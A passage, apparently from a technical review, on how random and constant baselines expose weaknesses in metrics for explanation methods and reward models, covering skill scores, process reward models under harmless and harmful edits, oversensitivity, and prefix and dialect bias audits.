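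The perfect-explanation test has a different weakness, because a worthless explanation can also pass it. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation, which marks the same pixels whatever the image, has the lowest possible sensitivity. They also argue that a good explanation may need some sensitivity, since if a model's output changes sharply with its input, its explanations should change too. So the decision tree's sensitivity of 0 shows that the measures did not wrongly penalise a correct explanation, but not that they can distinguish a correct explanation from a worthless one.

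Hedström and colleagues had earlier tested MAX-Sensitivity by damaging the model. They multiplied all of a network's weights by random factors, strongly enough to change its predictions, and checked whether the metric's score worsened. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it worsened in only 2.3% of comparisons, whereas a score that moved at random would have worsened in about half. The damaged networks' explanations were evidently steadier than those of the intact ones, which is possible when a network has stopped responding sensibly to its input. Low sensitivity is therefore poor evidence of quality by itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, still recommends max-sensitivity as a measure of stability, but also calls for a measure of faithfulness to the model.

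### A random explanation as the zero point

Bommer and colleagues used random explanations for a different purpose, to put several metrics on one scale. Their networks took a map of annual temperatures from a climate simulation as input and predicted which decade it came from. Each map had 144 × 95 = 13,680 grid points, and the random explanation assigned each point a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

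To combine this baseline with each metric, they borrowed the skill score from weather forecasting, which measures how far a forecast gets from a reference forecast towards a perfect one. Let $q_m$ be the result of the explanation method, $q_r$ that of the random explanation and $q^*$ the perfect result. Then

$$S = \frac{q_m - q_r}{q^* - q_r}, \qquad \text{which becomes } 1 - \frac{q_m}{q_r} \text{ when } q^* = 0.$$

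A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. For the simpler of the two networks, all the explanation methods had robustness skills between 0.85 and 0.93, so their explanations moved roughly 7% to 15% as much as random ones. Dividing every distance by the same constant would leave this ratio unchanged, so a skill score would have avoided the problem of units in the random-output test.

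*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) describes earlier studies as using the random explainer as a worst-case reference point, but an explanation method can score worse than random. One measure of faithfulness masks random sets of pixels and tests whether the network's output drops more when the explanation gave those pixels more total importance. On this measure, some methods in the climate study had negative skill, meaning they scored worse than the random explainer.

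For the robustness metrics, Bommer and colleagues drew a new random explanation each time the metric altered the input. Reusing the same random explanation would have given a sensitivity of 0, the perfect score, so calculating the skill score would have required dividing by zero.

Bommer and colleagues made one exception, for the randomisation metric, which tests whether an explanation depends on the network at all. The tester scrambles the network's weights, explains the same map again and computes the correlation between the two explanations. A low correlation is good, because a different network should get a different explanation. Two fresh random explanations have a correlation close to 0, so noise would get a nearly perfect score. They therefore used the same random explanation both times, which gave a correlation of 1, the worst result.

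Fresh draws would also have made the skill score meaningless. The correlation between two random maps on 13,680 grid points is typically about ±0.01, so a real method with a correlation of 0.2 would have a skill of −19 or +21, depending on the sign of the chance correlation.

Even a well-chosen random baseline can be too easy to beat. An explanation method that assigned 1 to 14 of the 13,680 grid points at random and 0 to the rest, and picked new points whenever the input changed, would carry no information. But because most points would stay at 0, the distance between two of its maps would be only about 5.3, compared with 47.7 for two maps of uniform random values. Its robustness skill would be 0.89, in the middle of the range for the real methods. A high skill score can therefore come from the shape of the distribution. The example does not overturn the climate results, because the real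 explanations were much less sparse.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses two controls that largely avoid this problem. One shuffles the values within each explanation, and the other replaces them with noise of the same amplitude. Shuffling the 14 marked points would produce a map just as sparse and unstable, so the useless method would get a skill of 0.

Testers can also use shuffling as a baseline for reward models. Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and edits change them by 0.05 on average. Its skill is 0.85 against a random reward model with a deviation of 0.33. If the tester instead pairs each original score with the score of a randomly chosen edited response, the deviation is 0.067 and the skill falls to 0.25, because edits change the scores about three-quarters as much as shuffling does.

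### Checking a reward-model metric at both ends

Like a metric for explanations, a metric for reward models should be tested on one scorer known to be good and one known to be useless. The tester should work out both expected results from the formula beforehand, and the results should be far apart. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) did this in *CoSy* for a metric that grades written descriptions of what a neuron in an image network responds to. An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the metric is the probability that one of them activates the neuron more than an ordinary picture does. A useless description should therefore score about 0.5. Across four networks, correct descriptions averaged 0.98 to 0.99 and random ones 0.44 to 0.49.

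The bias score fails this check because it averages 0 for both a perfect scorer and a random one. A skill score for bias would therefore have a near-zero denominator, as the randomisation metric does with fresh draws. A similar remedy is to use a control that does badly on bias, such as the group-bonus scorer.

The deviation separates a perfect scorer from a random one but not from a constant one, so testing a metric with only one uninformative scorer is not enough. Random scores show whether the metric can detect instability, and constant scores show whether it gives a good rating to a scorer that ignores its input.

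Rescaling can hide a difference that the raw metric shows. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) convert the average change in an explanation, $\Delta$, into a reliability index, $1/(1+\Delta)$. They interpret values close to 1 as highly stable and values near 0 as unstable or noise-like. Long explanations full of noise score near 0 because their distances are large. But if someone applied the index to a random reward model, $\Delta$ would be 1/3 and the index 0.75, so the model would look fairly stable even though it ignores its input.

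### Where the analogy with explanations fails

Two random explanation maps of 13,680 numbers each are almost never close, so one pair is enough to detect the randomness. A reward model outputs a single score, and two random scores are often close by chance, so testing a robustness metric on random rewards takes many more perturbation pairs.

The perfect end of the scale is harder to define for a reward model, because there is no agreed perfect output. A decision tree's sequence of tests determines which pixels mattered, but nothing comparable determines the right score for a poem. Human comparisons show at most which of two responses is better, and people disagree about that. Even if everyone agreed, the ranking would not determine how far apart the scores should be, so two equally good reward models could have very different deviations.

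Testers can avoid this problem on tasks where a rule decides the reward. For the prompt that asks for two ocean animals, a short program could give 1 to any response that names exactly two and 0 to the rest. Changing "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin" should leave the score at 1, and adding a whale should lower it to 0. A metric that reports instability after the first edit, or no change after the second, is faulty. One that gets both right could still fail on essays or advice, where no such program exists. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept the same limit for their own tests, which can rule out a metric that fails a simple case but can't show that a metric is reliable because it passes.

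## Process reward models under harmless and harmful edits

Mathematics is one of the few areas where testers know how a reward model's score should respond to an edit. Rewording a correct solution leaves it correct, and attaching it to a different question almost always makes it wrong. Many reward models for mathematics also give scores between 0 and 1, so a tester can compare them with a random reward model's scores without rescaling.

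### Scores for single steps

Xu and colleagues distinguish outcome reward models, which score a solution by its final output, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Suppose Jeff's work is 3 miles away and he walks there and back 5 times a week. A solution might first add 3 + 3 to get 6 miles a day, then multiply by 5 to get 30 miles a week. A process reward model might return 0.97 for the question with the first step, then 0.94 for the question with both steps.

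To compare whole solutions, a tester has to combine the step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into one number. *Reward Under Attack* covers two open models that need different rules for this. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates at each step the probability that the solution will succeed, so the solution's score is the last step score, $r_n$. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first wrong step, so the solution's score is the lowest step score, $\min_i r_i$. If a two-step solution had a bad first step scored 0.10 and a second step scored 0.60, it would get 0.60 under Skywork's rule and 0.10 under Qwen's.

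The rule also affects the random control. If the control draws one number per solution, its deviation is 1/3. If it draws a number for each of $n$ steps and keeps the lowest, the expected deviation is

$$\frac{2n}{(n+1)(2n+1)},$$

which is 0.33 for one step but only 0.09 for ten. The lowest of ten random numbers is nearly always small, so two such minimums are usually close together. The scores would look almost four times steadier without being any less random.

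Taking the minimum can even bias random scores. *EST-PRM* (2026), a set of stress tests for process reward models, includes an edit called step inflation, which adds redundant restatements or checks without changing the final answer. If the edit turned ten steps into twenty, the lowest random score would fall from 1/11 to 1/21 on average, and a tester could mistake this drop of 0.04 for a penalty on length. The average score would not drop under the last-step rule. The comparisons below use one random draw per solution, which avoids both effects.

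### Four harmless edits and four harmful ones

The benchmark in *Reward Under Attack* starts from ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step solutions in which human annotators marked the errors. GPT-4o edited the solutions in eight ways, four of which should preserve the meaning: rephrasing a step, making it wordier, making it more concise, and reordering its statements.

The other four edits should lower the score. Question shuffling pairs a solution with an unrelated problem, such as a solution about Jeff's walk to work with a question about a red rope. Numerical perturbation changes the numbers in the question to 8 miles and 7 trips, but the solution still uses 3 and 5. Reasoning hallucination inserts an unfounded assumption, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20. Question removal deletes the question and keeps the solution.

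GPT-4o also checked that each harmless edit changed only the wording and kept the operations, results and conclusion the same, and that each harmful edit introduced the intended fault. The researchers then inspected the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5 and excluded those where the edit had gone wrong.

Inspecting only the large changes can make a reward model look steadier than it is, because reviewers remove faulty edits that moved the score a lot but miss those that barely moved it. A quarter of a random model's changes exceed 0.5, and if reviewers discarded all of those pairs, its deviation would fall from 0.33 to 0.22. The researchers discarded only pairs they judged faulty, so the real effect is probably much smaller, but inspecting a random sample would have avoided it.

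Some of the harmful edits are also not clearly harmful. In the published example of a hallucination, the solution assumes that two numbers exceed 20 and then continues as before. If the calculation never uses the assumption, the answer may still be right, and a model that estimates the chance of success could justifiably lower its score only a little. It is also unclear what score a solution should get when there is no question.

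### When a large change is a good sign

*Reward Under Attack* reports the mean and standard deviation of the signed score change for each edit. This table adds a size column, which gives the root-mean-square change, $\sqrt{\text{mean}^2 + \text{SD}^2}$, and a last row for a random reward model, which the study did not include.

| Edit | Qwen, mean (SD) | Qwen, size | Skywork, mean (SD) | Skywork, size |
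|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.03 | −0.02 (0.05) | 0.05 |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | 0.02 | −0.03 (0.06) | 0.07 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | 0.02 | −0.04 (0.07) | 0.08 |
| Reordering | −0.03 (0.08) | 0.09 | −0.02 (0.05) | 0.05 |
| Question shuffling | −0.32 (0.35) | 0.47 | −0.20 (0.25) | 0.32 |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | 0.89 | −0.45 (0.30) | 0.54 |
| Hallucination | −0.78 (0.35) | 0.85 | −0.15 (0.30) | 0.34 |
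| Question removal | −0.07 (0.15) | 0.17 | −0.20 (0.25) | 0.32 |
| Random scores, any edit | 0 (0.41) | 0.41 | 0 (0.41) | 0.41 |

Rephrasing moves Qwen's score about a thirteenth as much as it would move a random score. Changing the numbers moves it more than twice as much as a random score. The deviation always lies between the absolute value of the mean change and the root-mean-square change, so for changed numbers it is between 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Qwen was right to change its score this much, because the solution no longer fitted its question. An auditor who assumed that random scores mark the limit of instability would wrongly conclude that Qwen had failed badly.

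Random scores cannot produce such a large average drop, because they average 0.5 before and after every edit. A score between 0 and 1 can fall by no more than its own value, so Qwen's original scores in that row must have averaged at least 0.85.

Pooling the edits would make the comparison more misleading. If each of the eight edits had the same number of pairs, the overall root-mean-square change would be 0.47 for Qwen, 0.41 for random scores and 0.28 for Skywork. Qwen would appear less robust than random scores, mainly because it gave much lower scores to two kinds of faulty solution.

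A better summary subtracts the average drop under harmless edits from the average drop under harmful ones. This contrast is 0.49 for Qwen and 0.22 for Skywork. It is 0 for both a random reward model and a constant one, although the constant model would score perfectly on deviation alone. If all the original solutions were correct, a scorer that gave 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every spoiled one would have a contrast of 1.

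The contrast also protects against regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a tester used only solutions that had originally scored above 0.8, so that a harmful edit had room to lower the score. Random scores for those solutions would average 0.9 before the edit and 0.5 after it. This drop of 0.4 is nearly as large as Skywork's drop for changed numbers, but random scores would fall just as much after rephrasing, so the contrast would still be 0.

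### Conflicting results for shuffled questions

*Reward Under Attack* reports inconsistent results for question shuffling. According to the text and a figure caption, Skywork reliably penalises mismatched questions, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen keeps its high scores. In the appendix table, however, Qwen's average drop is larger than Skywork's (0.32 against 0.20).

Qwen's two results are compatible because the most common change in score can differ from the mean change. If 60% of its scores stayed the same and 40% fell by 0.8, the mean change would be −0.32 and the standard deviation 0.39, not far from the reported 0.35.

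Skywork's are not. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the share lying at least $k$ below the mean is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2}.$$

Skywork's score changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more, too few to call such a drop reliable. Perhaps someone swapped the two models' entries in that row of the table. That would make Skywork's average drop the larger one, as the text implies, but at most 35% of its scores could then have fallen that far. Until someone recomputes the figures from the data, the claim that the two models fail in opposite ways on shuffled questions is not safe to rely on.

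The 2025 version of *Reward Under Attack* concluded that a substantial fraction of corrupted solutions kept unchanged or high rewards. For Qwen, the same inequality applied to the later table implies that at most 17% of solutions with an inserted, hallucinated assumption could have kept their full score. The paper suggests that process reward models may mainly detect fluent reasoning rather than verify logic. On these edits, that description fits Skywork better than Qwen, whose score falls sharply when a fluent solution uses the wrong numbers.

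Xu and colleagues earlier tested similar edits on a smaller Skywork model. Changing the numbers in the question caused the largest absolute score changes, especially on grade-school word problems. Shuffling the questions caused moderate changes, and removing them caused small ones. This weakly supports the table, where Skywork's score also falls much more for changed numbers than for shuffled questions.

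Another test measured whether the edits affected best-of-N selection. Using the 7B Skywork model to choose among 16 solutions gave an average accuracy of 67.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for a single solution. Deleting the question from the reward model's input lowered accuracy only slightly, to 67.2%, while replacing it with another question lowered accuracy to 64.7%.

A different outcome reward model, choosing among eight solutions by a much weaker language model, raised accuracy from 24.8% for a single solution to 35.2%. With shuffled questions, it reached 24.0%. Random selection has the same average accuracy as taking a single solution, so a reward model given the wrong question is roughly as useful as a random one. This assumes that the single solutions were sampled with the same settings as the eight; otherwise, the accuracy of random selection could be somewhat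 higher or lower than 24.8%.

An edit can lower the average score only modestly while making the ranking nearly useless. A tester who plans to use the model for best-of-N selection needs to measure both effects.

### Scores without a common scale

A random baseline is easy to choose for process reward models with scores from 0 to 1, but the reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for gender bias have no fixed range. Compared with random scores from 0 to 1, Eurus-RM-7B, with an average absolute gap of 26.975, would look more than 100 times less stable, and ArmoRM-8B, with a gap of 0.002, would look more than 100 times more stable.

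Both comparisons are meaningless because each model has its own units, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn against comparing raw gaps across models. ArmoRM's scores can be tiny even when the answers differ a lot. In an example from *Discretizing Reward Models*, its scores for eight answers to a factual question ranged from 0.031 to 0.084, so a gap of 0.002 would be about 4% of that range.

Testers can remove the scale by standardising the scores, converting them to ranks, or keeping only the direction of each difference. The controls' results depend on which method is used.

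| Measure | Random reward model | Constant reward model | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw deviation | a third of the chosen range | 0 | nothing, but it depends on the units |
| Deviation divided by the standard deviation of scores | 1.15 | undefined (0/0) | the original units |
| Rank correlation before and after the edit | 0 on average | undefined | shifts shared by all responses |
| Share of pairs in which the score rises | 50% | 0%, since every pair ties | the size of every change |

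Standardising keeps the most information, but it treats the spread of a model's scores as meaningful. Suppose a model returned 0.5 plus rounding errors of a millionth, which changed unpredictably with each edit. Its scores would be practically constant, but dividing by their standard deviation would make it look as unstable as a random reward model. Standardising is fair when a model's units are arbitrary, but not when its scores are probabilities. If a process reward model gave nearly all correct solutions about 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the raw score would be more informative, because standardising would turn a change of 0.03 after a harmless edit into 0.6 standard deviations, about half the value for a random reward model.

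Xu and colleagues used ranks. They generated between 4 and 32 solutions to each question, ranked them by score before and after an edit, and computed Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that solution $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of solutions. A value of 1 means that the order did not change. Deleting the question gave the highest correlation of the edits they compared, and the correlation rose as the number of solutions grew.

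A random reward model has an average correlation of 0 regardless of the number of solutions, so chance does not explain the rise. Its correlation on a single question is very noisy, though, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ solutions, which is 0.58 for four solutions and 0.18 for 32. With four solutions, one question in 24 would show a perfect correlation. Averaging over 500 questions reduces the standard deviation with four solutions to 0.03.

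Rank correlation is a poor measure of whether a model's scores respond to harmful edits to the question. If changing the numbers in the question lowered the scores of all 32 solutions by exactly 0.85, the correlation between the rankings before and after the edit would be 1, the same as if no score had changed. Comparing harmful and harmless edits requires the scores themselves, or at least a ranking that includes both original and edited versions.

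The simplest option is to keep only the direction of each score change. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report accuracy and the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which one version scores higher. Random scores give log-odds of 0 on average, whatever their range. But a model that lowered the score of every rephrased solution by 0.0001 would get the most extreme result possible, though the change would be unnoticeable in use. Direction is most useful when only the order of scores matters, or alongside a measure of size.

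### Equally good responses with different scores

A response and its harmlessly edited version deserve the same score. Many pairs of unedited responses also deserve equal scores, and *Discretizing Reward Models* uses such pairs to measure oversensitivity, its term for the tendency to score equally good responses differently.

One of its prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so either name is correct. Skywork V1, a reward model for chat, gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

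Oversensitivity matters because common reinforcement-learning algorithms compare each response's reward with a baseline, such as the batch average. If two correct answers get different rewards, training pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring one for no good reason, and whatever trait raised the score can become more common in the model's responses.

Let $u(a)$ be the true quality of response $a$ and $r(a)$ its score, with both responses answering the same prompt. Testers choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and treat any smaller score gap as a tie. Then

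$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \,\big|\, u(a) > u(b)\big),$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \,\big|\, u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

The Wimbledon prompt had six correct answers and two wrong ones, which makes 12 pairs of unequal quality and 16 of equal quality. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM separated 7 of the 12 unequal pairs in the right direction (a discriminative ability of 58%) and treated 3 of the 16 equal pairs as ties (a specificity of 19%). Eight uniform random scores, stretched to the same range, would average 39% and 21%, so on this prompt ArmoRM was better than random at separating right answers from wrong ones but no better at recognising answers of equal quality.

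*Discretizing Reward Models* shows mathematically how a model can combine perfect accuracy with this kind of randomness. Suppose quality comes in whole-number levels and the score equals the quality plus noise drawn uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2. The bands for different levels never overlap, so the better response always scores higher. Within a level, the model is a random reward model on a band of width 1. Its specificity is the chance that two random scores lie within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other, which is $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$ and falls to 0 when there is no tolerance.

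The researchers tested four trained reward models on the part of *RewardBench 2* whose prompts can have several correct answers. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at a tenth of the spread. They also tried a remedy called reward clustering, which groups responses with similar scores and replaces the scores with whole numbers. The last two rows of the table give calculated values for unclustered controls.

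| Scorer | Discriminative ability, raw | Specificity, raw | Average, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, clustered | Average, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 70.8% | 97.4% | 52.5% | 74.9% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 71.7% | 96.0% | 50.4% | 73.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 69.2% | 82.6% | 78.5% | 80.6% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 64.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% | 70.7% |
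| Random | 41% | 19% | 30% | – | – | – |
| Constant | 0% | 100% | 50% | – | – | – |

The constant scorer averages 50%, 20 points more than the random scorer. It gets this result only if the code treats equal scores as ties, because rescaling identical scores means dividing by zero. The random scorer's results are based on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Stretching each prompt's lowest and highest scores to 0 and 1 would reduce the random scorer's specificity to 14% with eight responses, because the lowest and highest scores could then never tie.

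All four trained models do much better than random scores on both measures, but their specificities are only 35% to 45%. A scorer that placed correct answers at random in the upper half of the scale and wrong ones at random in the lower half would have a specificity of 36% and a discriminative ability of 98% at the same tolerance. The models' scores for equally good answers are therefore spread almost as widely as random numbers. However, the benchmark treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, so if some are nearly right, a model that reasonably scores them higher loses specificity.

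Reward clustering scores each response four times with a small random fraction of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). It uses the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is, then groups responses only if their scores are probably within a chosen distance of one another. The improvement in specificity came with a drawback, most visible for GRM, where the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one fell from 83.3% to 35.3%.

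Clustering would remove little of the noise from a random reward model that draws a new number at each call. The model's four scores for a response would vary so much that the method could rarely show with confidence that two responses were close. Even for two responses with the same estimated score, 80% confidence would require counting scores as close when they were up to about half the scale apart. Most responses would therefore stay in groups of their own and get different whole numbers, so they would still be ranked by noise.

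The training experiments give some evidence that oversensitivity does harm. In one, the researchers trained a reward model on preferences that were 80% about following instructions and 20% about using hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and became worse at following instructions. Clustering reduced the hedging and largely preserved the model's ability to follow instructions.

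A second experiment in *Discretizing Reward Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four real reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant losses. However, each comparison used only three runs, and one large drop was counted as a tie. With Skywork V2 and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark averaged 51.6% with raw rewards and 33.4% with clustered ones. One clustered run had failed, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points and made the drop statistically insignificant. All the experiments used the same starting model and training algorithm, so the benefit may not carry over to others.

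## Demographic audits where weak or inconsistent models look unbiased

A demographic audit keeps a text the same and changes who wrote it, who it is about or who is asking. A random reward model passes easily because its score changes have no consistent direction. Some trained models also pass, or come close, for reasons that have little to do with fairness.

### Two measures of prefix bias

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement of identity before a response and checked whether the reward model then preferred it. One comparison used "I am a woman.", "I am a man." and no prefix. Another described the writer as black, white or Hispanic. Most of the reward models were trained on Reddit questions and answers, where upvotes show which of two comments readers preferred.

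These reward models read two responses at once. The program shows them in both orders, and the response listed first in the higher-scoring order wins. Let $M(q,a,b)$ be 1 if response $a$ beats response $b$ to question $q$, and 0 otherwise. The win-rate deviation compares a response with itself under two prefixes, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\omega(p_1,p_2) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(q_i,\; p_1 a_i,\; p_2 a_i) - \frac{1}{2}.$$

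The accuracy deviation uses two different responses, the better one $a_i^+$ and the worse one $a_i^-$, and measures how far the prefixes move accuracy from its level without them:

$$\alpha(p_1,p_2) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(q_i,\; p_1 a_i^+,\; p_2 a_i^-) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(q_i,\; a_i^+,\; a_i^-).$$

If ω is 0.40, the first prefix wins 90% of the time. If α is −0.10, the prefixes lower the model's accuracy by ten percentage points.

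A random reward model would get 0 on both measures, apart from sampling error, because each prefix would win half the time and the better response would win half the time with or without prefixes. Despite their names, these measures differ from the deviation, which is 1/3 for random scores. Both average over all the texts before any absolute value is taken, so opposite preferences cancel, as they do in the bias score. A constant reward model would get an ω of −0.5, the most extreme value possible, because ties count against the first prefix.

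One of the reward models was built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal questions. It chose a response prefixed with "I am a woman." over the same response without a prefix 98.8% of the time, and over the same response prefixed with "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. Its accuracy without prefixes was 79.1%. Adding the woman prefix to only the worse response lowered this to 61.1%, and adding it to only the better response raised it to 88.0%. When both responses had the same prefix, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The prefix evidently raised the score of the response that had it, without stopping the model from distinguishing better responses from worse ones.

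### An inaccurate model with a low accuracy deviation

Kumar and colleagues trained seven reward models on the legal questions, each from a different language model. They summarised each one by averaging the absolute values of ω and α over the prefix combinations. The last row of this table gives calculated values for a random reward model with 1,000 comparisons, which the study did not include.

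| Starting model | Accuracy | Win-rate deviation, gender | Win-rate deviation, race | Accuracy deviation, gender | Accuracy deviation, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-350m | 70.6% | 0.439 | 0.322 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
| flan-t5-large | 79.5% | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.110 | 0.123 |
| gpt-j-6b | 79.5% | 0.417 | 0.380 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| falcon-7b | 79.4% | 0.364 | 0.333 | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| llama-7b | 79.1% | 0.454 | 0.409 | 0.096 | 0.118 |
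| llama-2-7b | 79.1% | 0.441 | 0.366 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| llama-2-13b | 81.9% | 0.374 | 0.335 | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| Random scores | 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The least accurate model, opt-350m, has the lowest accuracy deviation for both gender and race, so an auditor who saw only the last two columns would probably recommend it. Its deviation for race is barely above what random scores would give.

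The win-rate deviation rules out random scoring by opt-350m. When two responses differed only in a gender prefix, the model's favoured prefix won 94% of the time on average, and for race the figure was 82%. Random scores would give 51%. Its gender figure is in the middle of the seven models, so it is hard to describe as insensitive to the prefixes. Kumar and colleagues nonetheless described it as having low susceptibility to bias, which they attributed to its low accuracy, and left it out of their later analysis.

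Low accuracy is part of the explanation. If prefixes only made the scores erratic, accuracy would drift towards 50%. Without prefixes, opt-350m is only 21 points above 50%, while the other six models are 29 to 32 points above it. Its accuracy deviation for gender is 20% of this margin, slightly more than the 18% for the two Llama 2 models. Its deviation for race is 12% of the margin, which is still the smallest share; the next lowest is 19%.

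A prefix that consistently favours one side can push accuracy well below 50%. If a model always chose the response with the woman prefix, its accuracy would be 100% when the better response had that prefix and 0% when the worse one did. A model that started at 70% would gain 30 points in one case and lose 70 in the other, an average absolute change of 50 points. A model that started at 50% would have the same average, so a weak model can have a very large accuracy deviation.

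A better explanation for opt-350m is that the prefix bonus is small compared with the usual score gap between two different responses. Let $g$ be the gap in favour of the better response and $b$ the bonus that a prefix gives to the worse one. The prefix reverses a correct ranking only if $0 < g < b$, so

$$\alpha = -P(0 < g < b).$$

When the two responses are identical, $g$ is 0 and any positive bonus decides the result. A small but very consistent bonus would produce a high win-rate deviation with a low accuracy deviation.

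The summary figures also understate the worst cases. For Llama 2 7B, the 0.053 for gender is the average absolute change over nine combinations of prefixes. The nine include the comparison without prefixes, where the change is zero by definition, and two that put the same prefix on both responses. The largest change was the 18-point drop. A signed average would have hidden even more, because the gains and losses would have partly cancelled to leave a drop of 1.7 points.

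Other audits also include weak models that look relatively fair. *HALF* (2025) tested language models on medical questions whose wording invites errors in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 answered 77.5% correctly and had the highest bias, 14.39, while a small Llama model answered 35.7% correctly and had a bias of only 4.26. *HALF* presents this as evidence that strong performance does not guarantee fairness. The small model's bias may also be low because it had few correct answers to lose. The pattern isn't universal, since a mid-sized Llama model had a bias of 14.62 on a mental-health task where it performed similarly to the closed-source models.

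In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found little sign that weaker reward models look less biased. They used rule-based programs to translate 1,843 *RewardBench* comparisons into African American English, then measured the accuracy of 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 models. The least accurate model, at 70%, lost 6 points, while two others at 71% lost only 1 and 2 points. So low accuracy does not reliably produce a small drop, though it is a reason to distrust one.

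### A biased model with chance accuracy

Prefixes can also make a trained model look random. On questions about human resources, Kumar and colleagues put the man prefix on the better response and the woman prefix on the worse one, and Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell to 47.08%. With 1,000 comparisons, a random reward model's accuracy would be between 46.9% and 53.1% about 95% of the time, so a reader could not tell from this figure alone whether the model was trained or random.

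Swapping the prefixes would distinguish a random model from one that favours the woman prefix. The random model's accuracy would stay near 50%, whereas the other model should become much more accurate. On the legal questions, where Llama 2 7B had a similar preference, the same swap raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 84.9%.

### Dialect gaps that average to zero

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. The answer was the same in both versions. Each model's bias score was its average gap across the problems, where the gap is the score with the standard version minus the score with the African American English version. Eight models had a statistically significant average gap. The exceptions were two Skywork reward models, one based on Llama 3B and the other on Gemma 27B, each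 with an average gap of −0.03.

These averages don't mean that the two models scored both dialects alike. The significance test divides the average gap $\bar d$ by its standard error to get a statistic $t$, so the published figures also give the standard deviation of the individual gaps:

$$s = \frac{|\bar d|\,\sqrt{n}}{|t|}.$$

The standard deviation of the score gaps between dialects is about 1.6 for the Llama model and 3.4 for the Gemma model, although both figures are rough because the averages are rounded. Changing the dialect typically moved the Gemma model's score by roughly a hundred times the average gap. A 70B model from the research institute Ai2 also had an average gap of 0.03, in the other direction, but the standard deviation of its gaps was only 0.5, and its bias was statistically significant.

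The test therefore favours inconsistent models, because the more a model's gaps vary, the larger their average must be to count as significant. A random reward model would pass 95% of the time. Its $|t|$ would average 0.8, compared with 0.67 and 0.31 for the two Skywork models.

Yang found that the direction of the preference depended on the kind of problem. Pooled across the ten models, the average gap was +0.43 for programming problems, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The programming gap favours standard English, and the logic and planning gaps favour African American English. The overall average, weighted by the number of problems of each kind, is only 0.07.

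Opposite dialect preferences can cancel out completely in an average. Suppose a reward model with scores between 0 and 1 always scores programming problems 0.40 higher in standard English and planning problems 0.40 higher in African American English. If an auditor tests 100 problems of each type in both dialects, the average difference between the dialects is zero.

| | Model with opposite preferences | Random reward model |
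|---|---|---|
| Average gap, programming | +0.40 | 0, give or take 0.08 |
| Average gap, planning | −0.40 | 0, give or take 0.08 |
| Average gap, all 200 (bias score) | 0 | 0, give or take 0.06 |
| Average absolute gap, all 200 (deviation) | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The bias score does not distinguish the two models and the deviation barely does, but the averages for each kind of problem clearly do. A student who wanted help with programming could reasonably complain about the first model, even if it scored highly on someone else's planning problem.

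The published task averages do not show whether the two Skywork models are like the first column. Yang writes that every model's preference changes with the topic, but the averages combine all ten models and give more weight to those with large score ranges. A second experiment gives clearer evidence that neither Skywork model is random. The models scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Some, such as "wanna", appeared only in the dialect texts, and others, such as "Calculate", only in the standard ones. Both Skywork models scored the dialect words about 0.3 standard deviations higher. The direction varied by dialect for the Gemma model, which scored words from Singaporean English 0.52 standard deviations higher than standard ones, but words from Indian English 0.57 lower.

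### Cancellation across datasets and models

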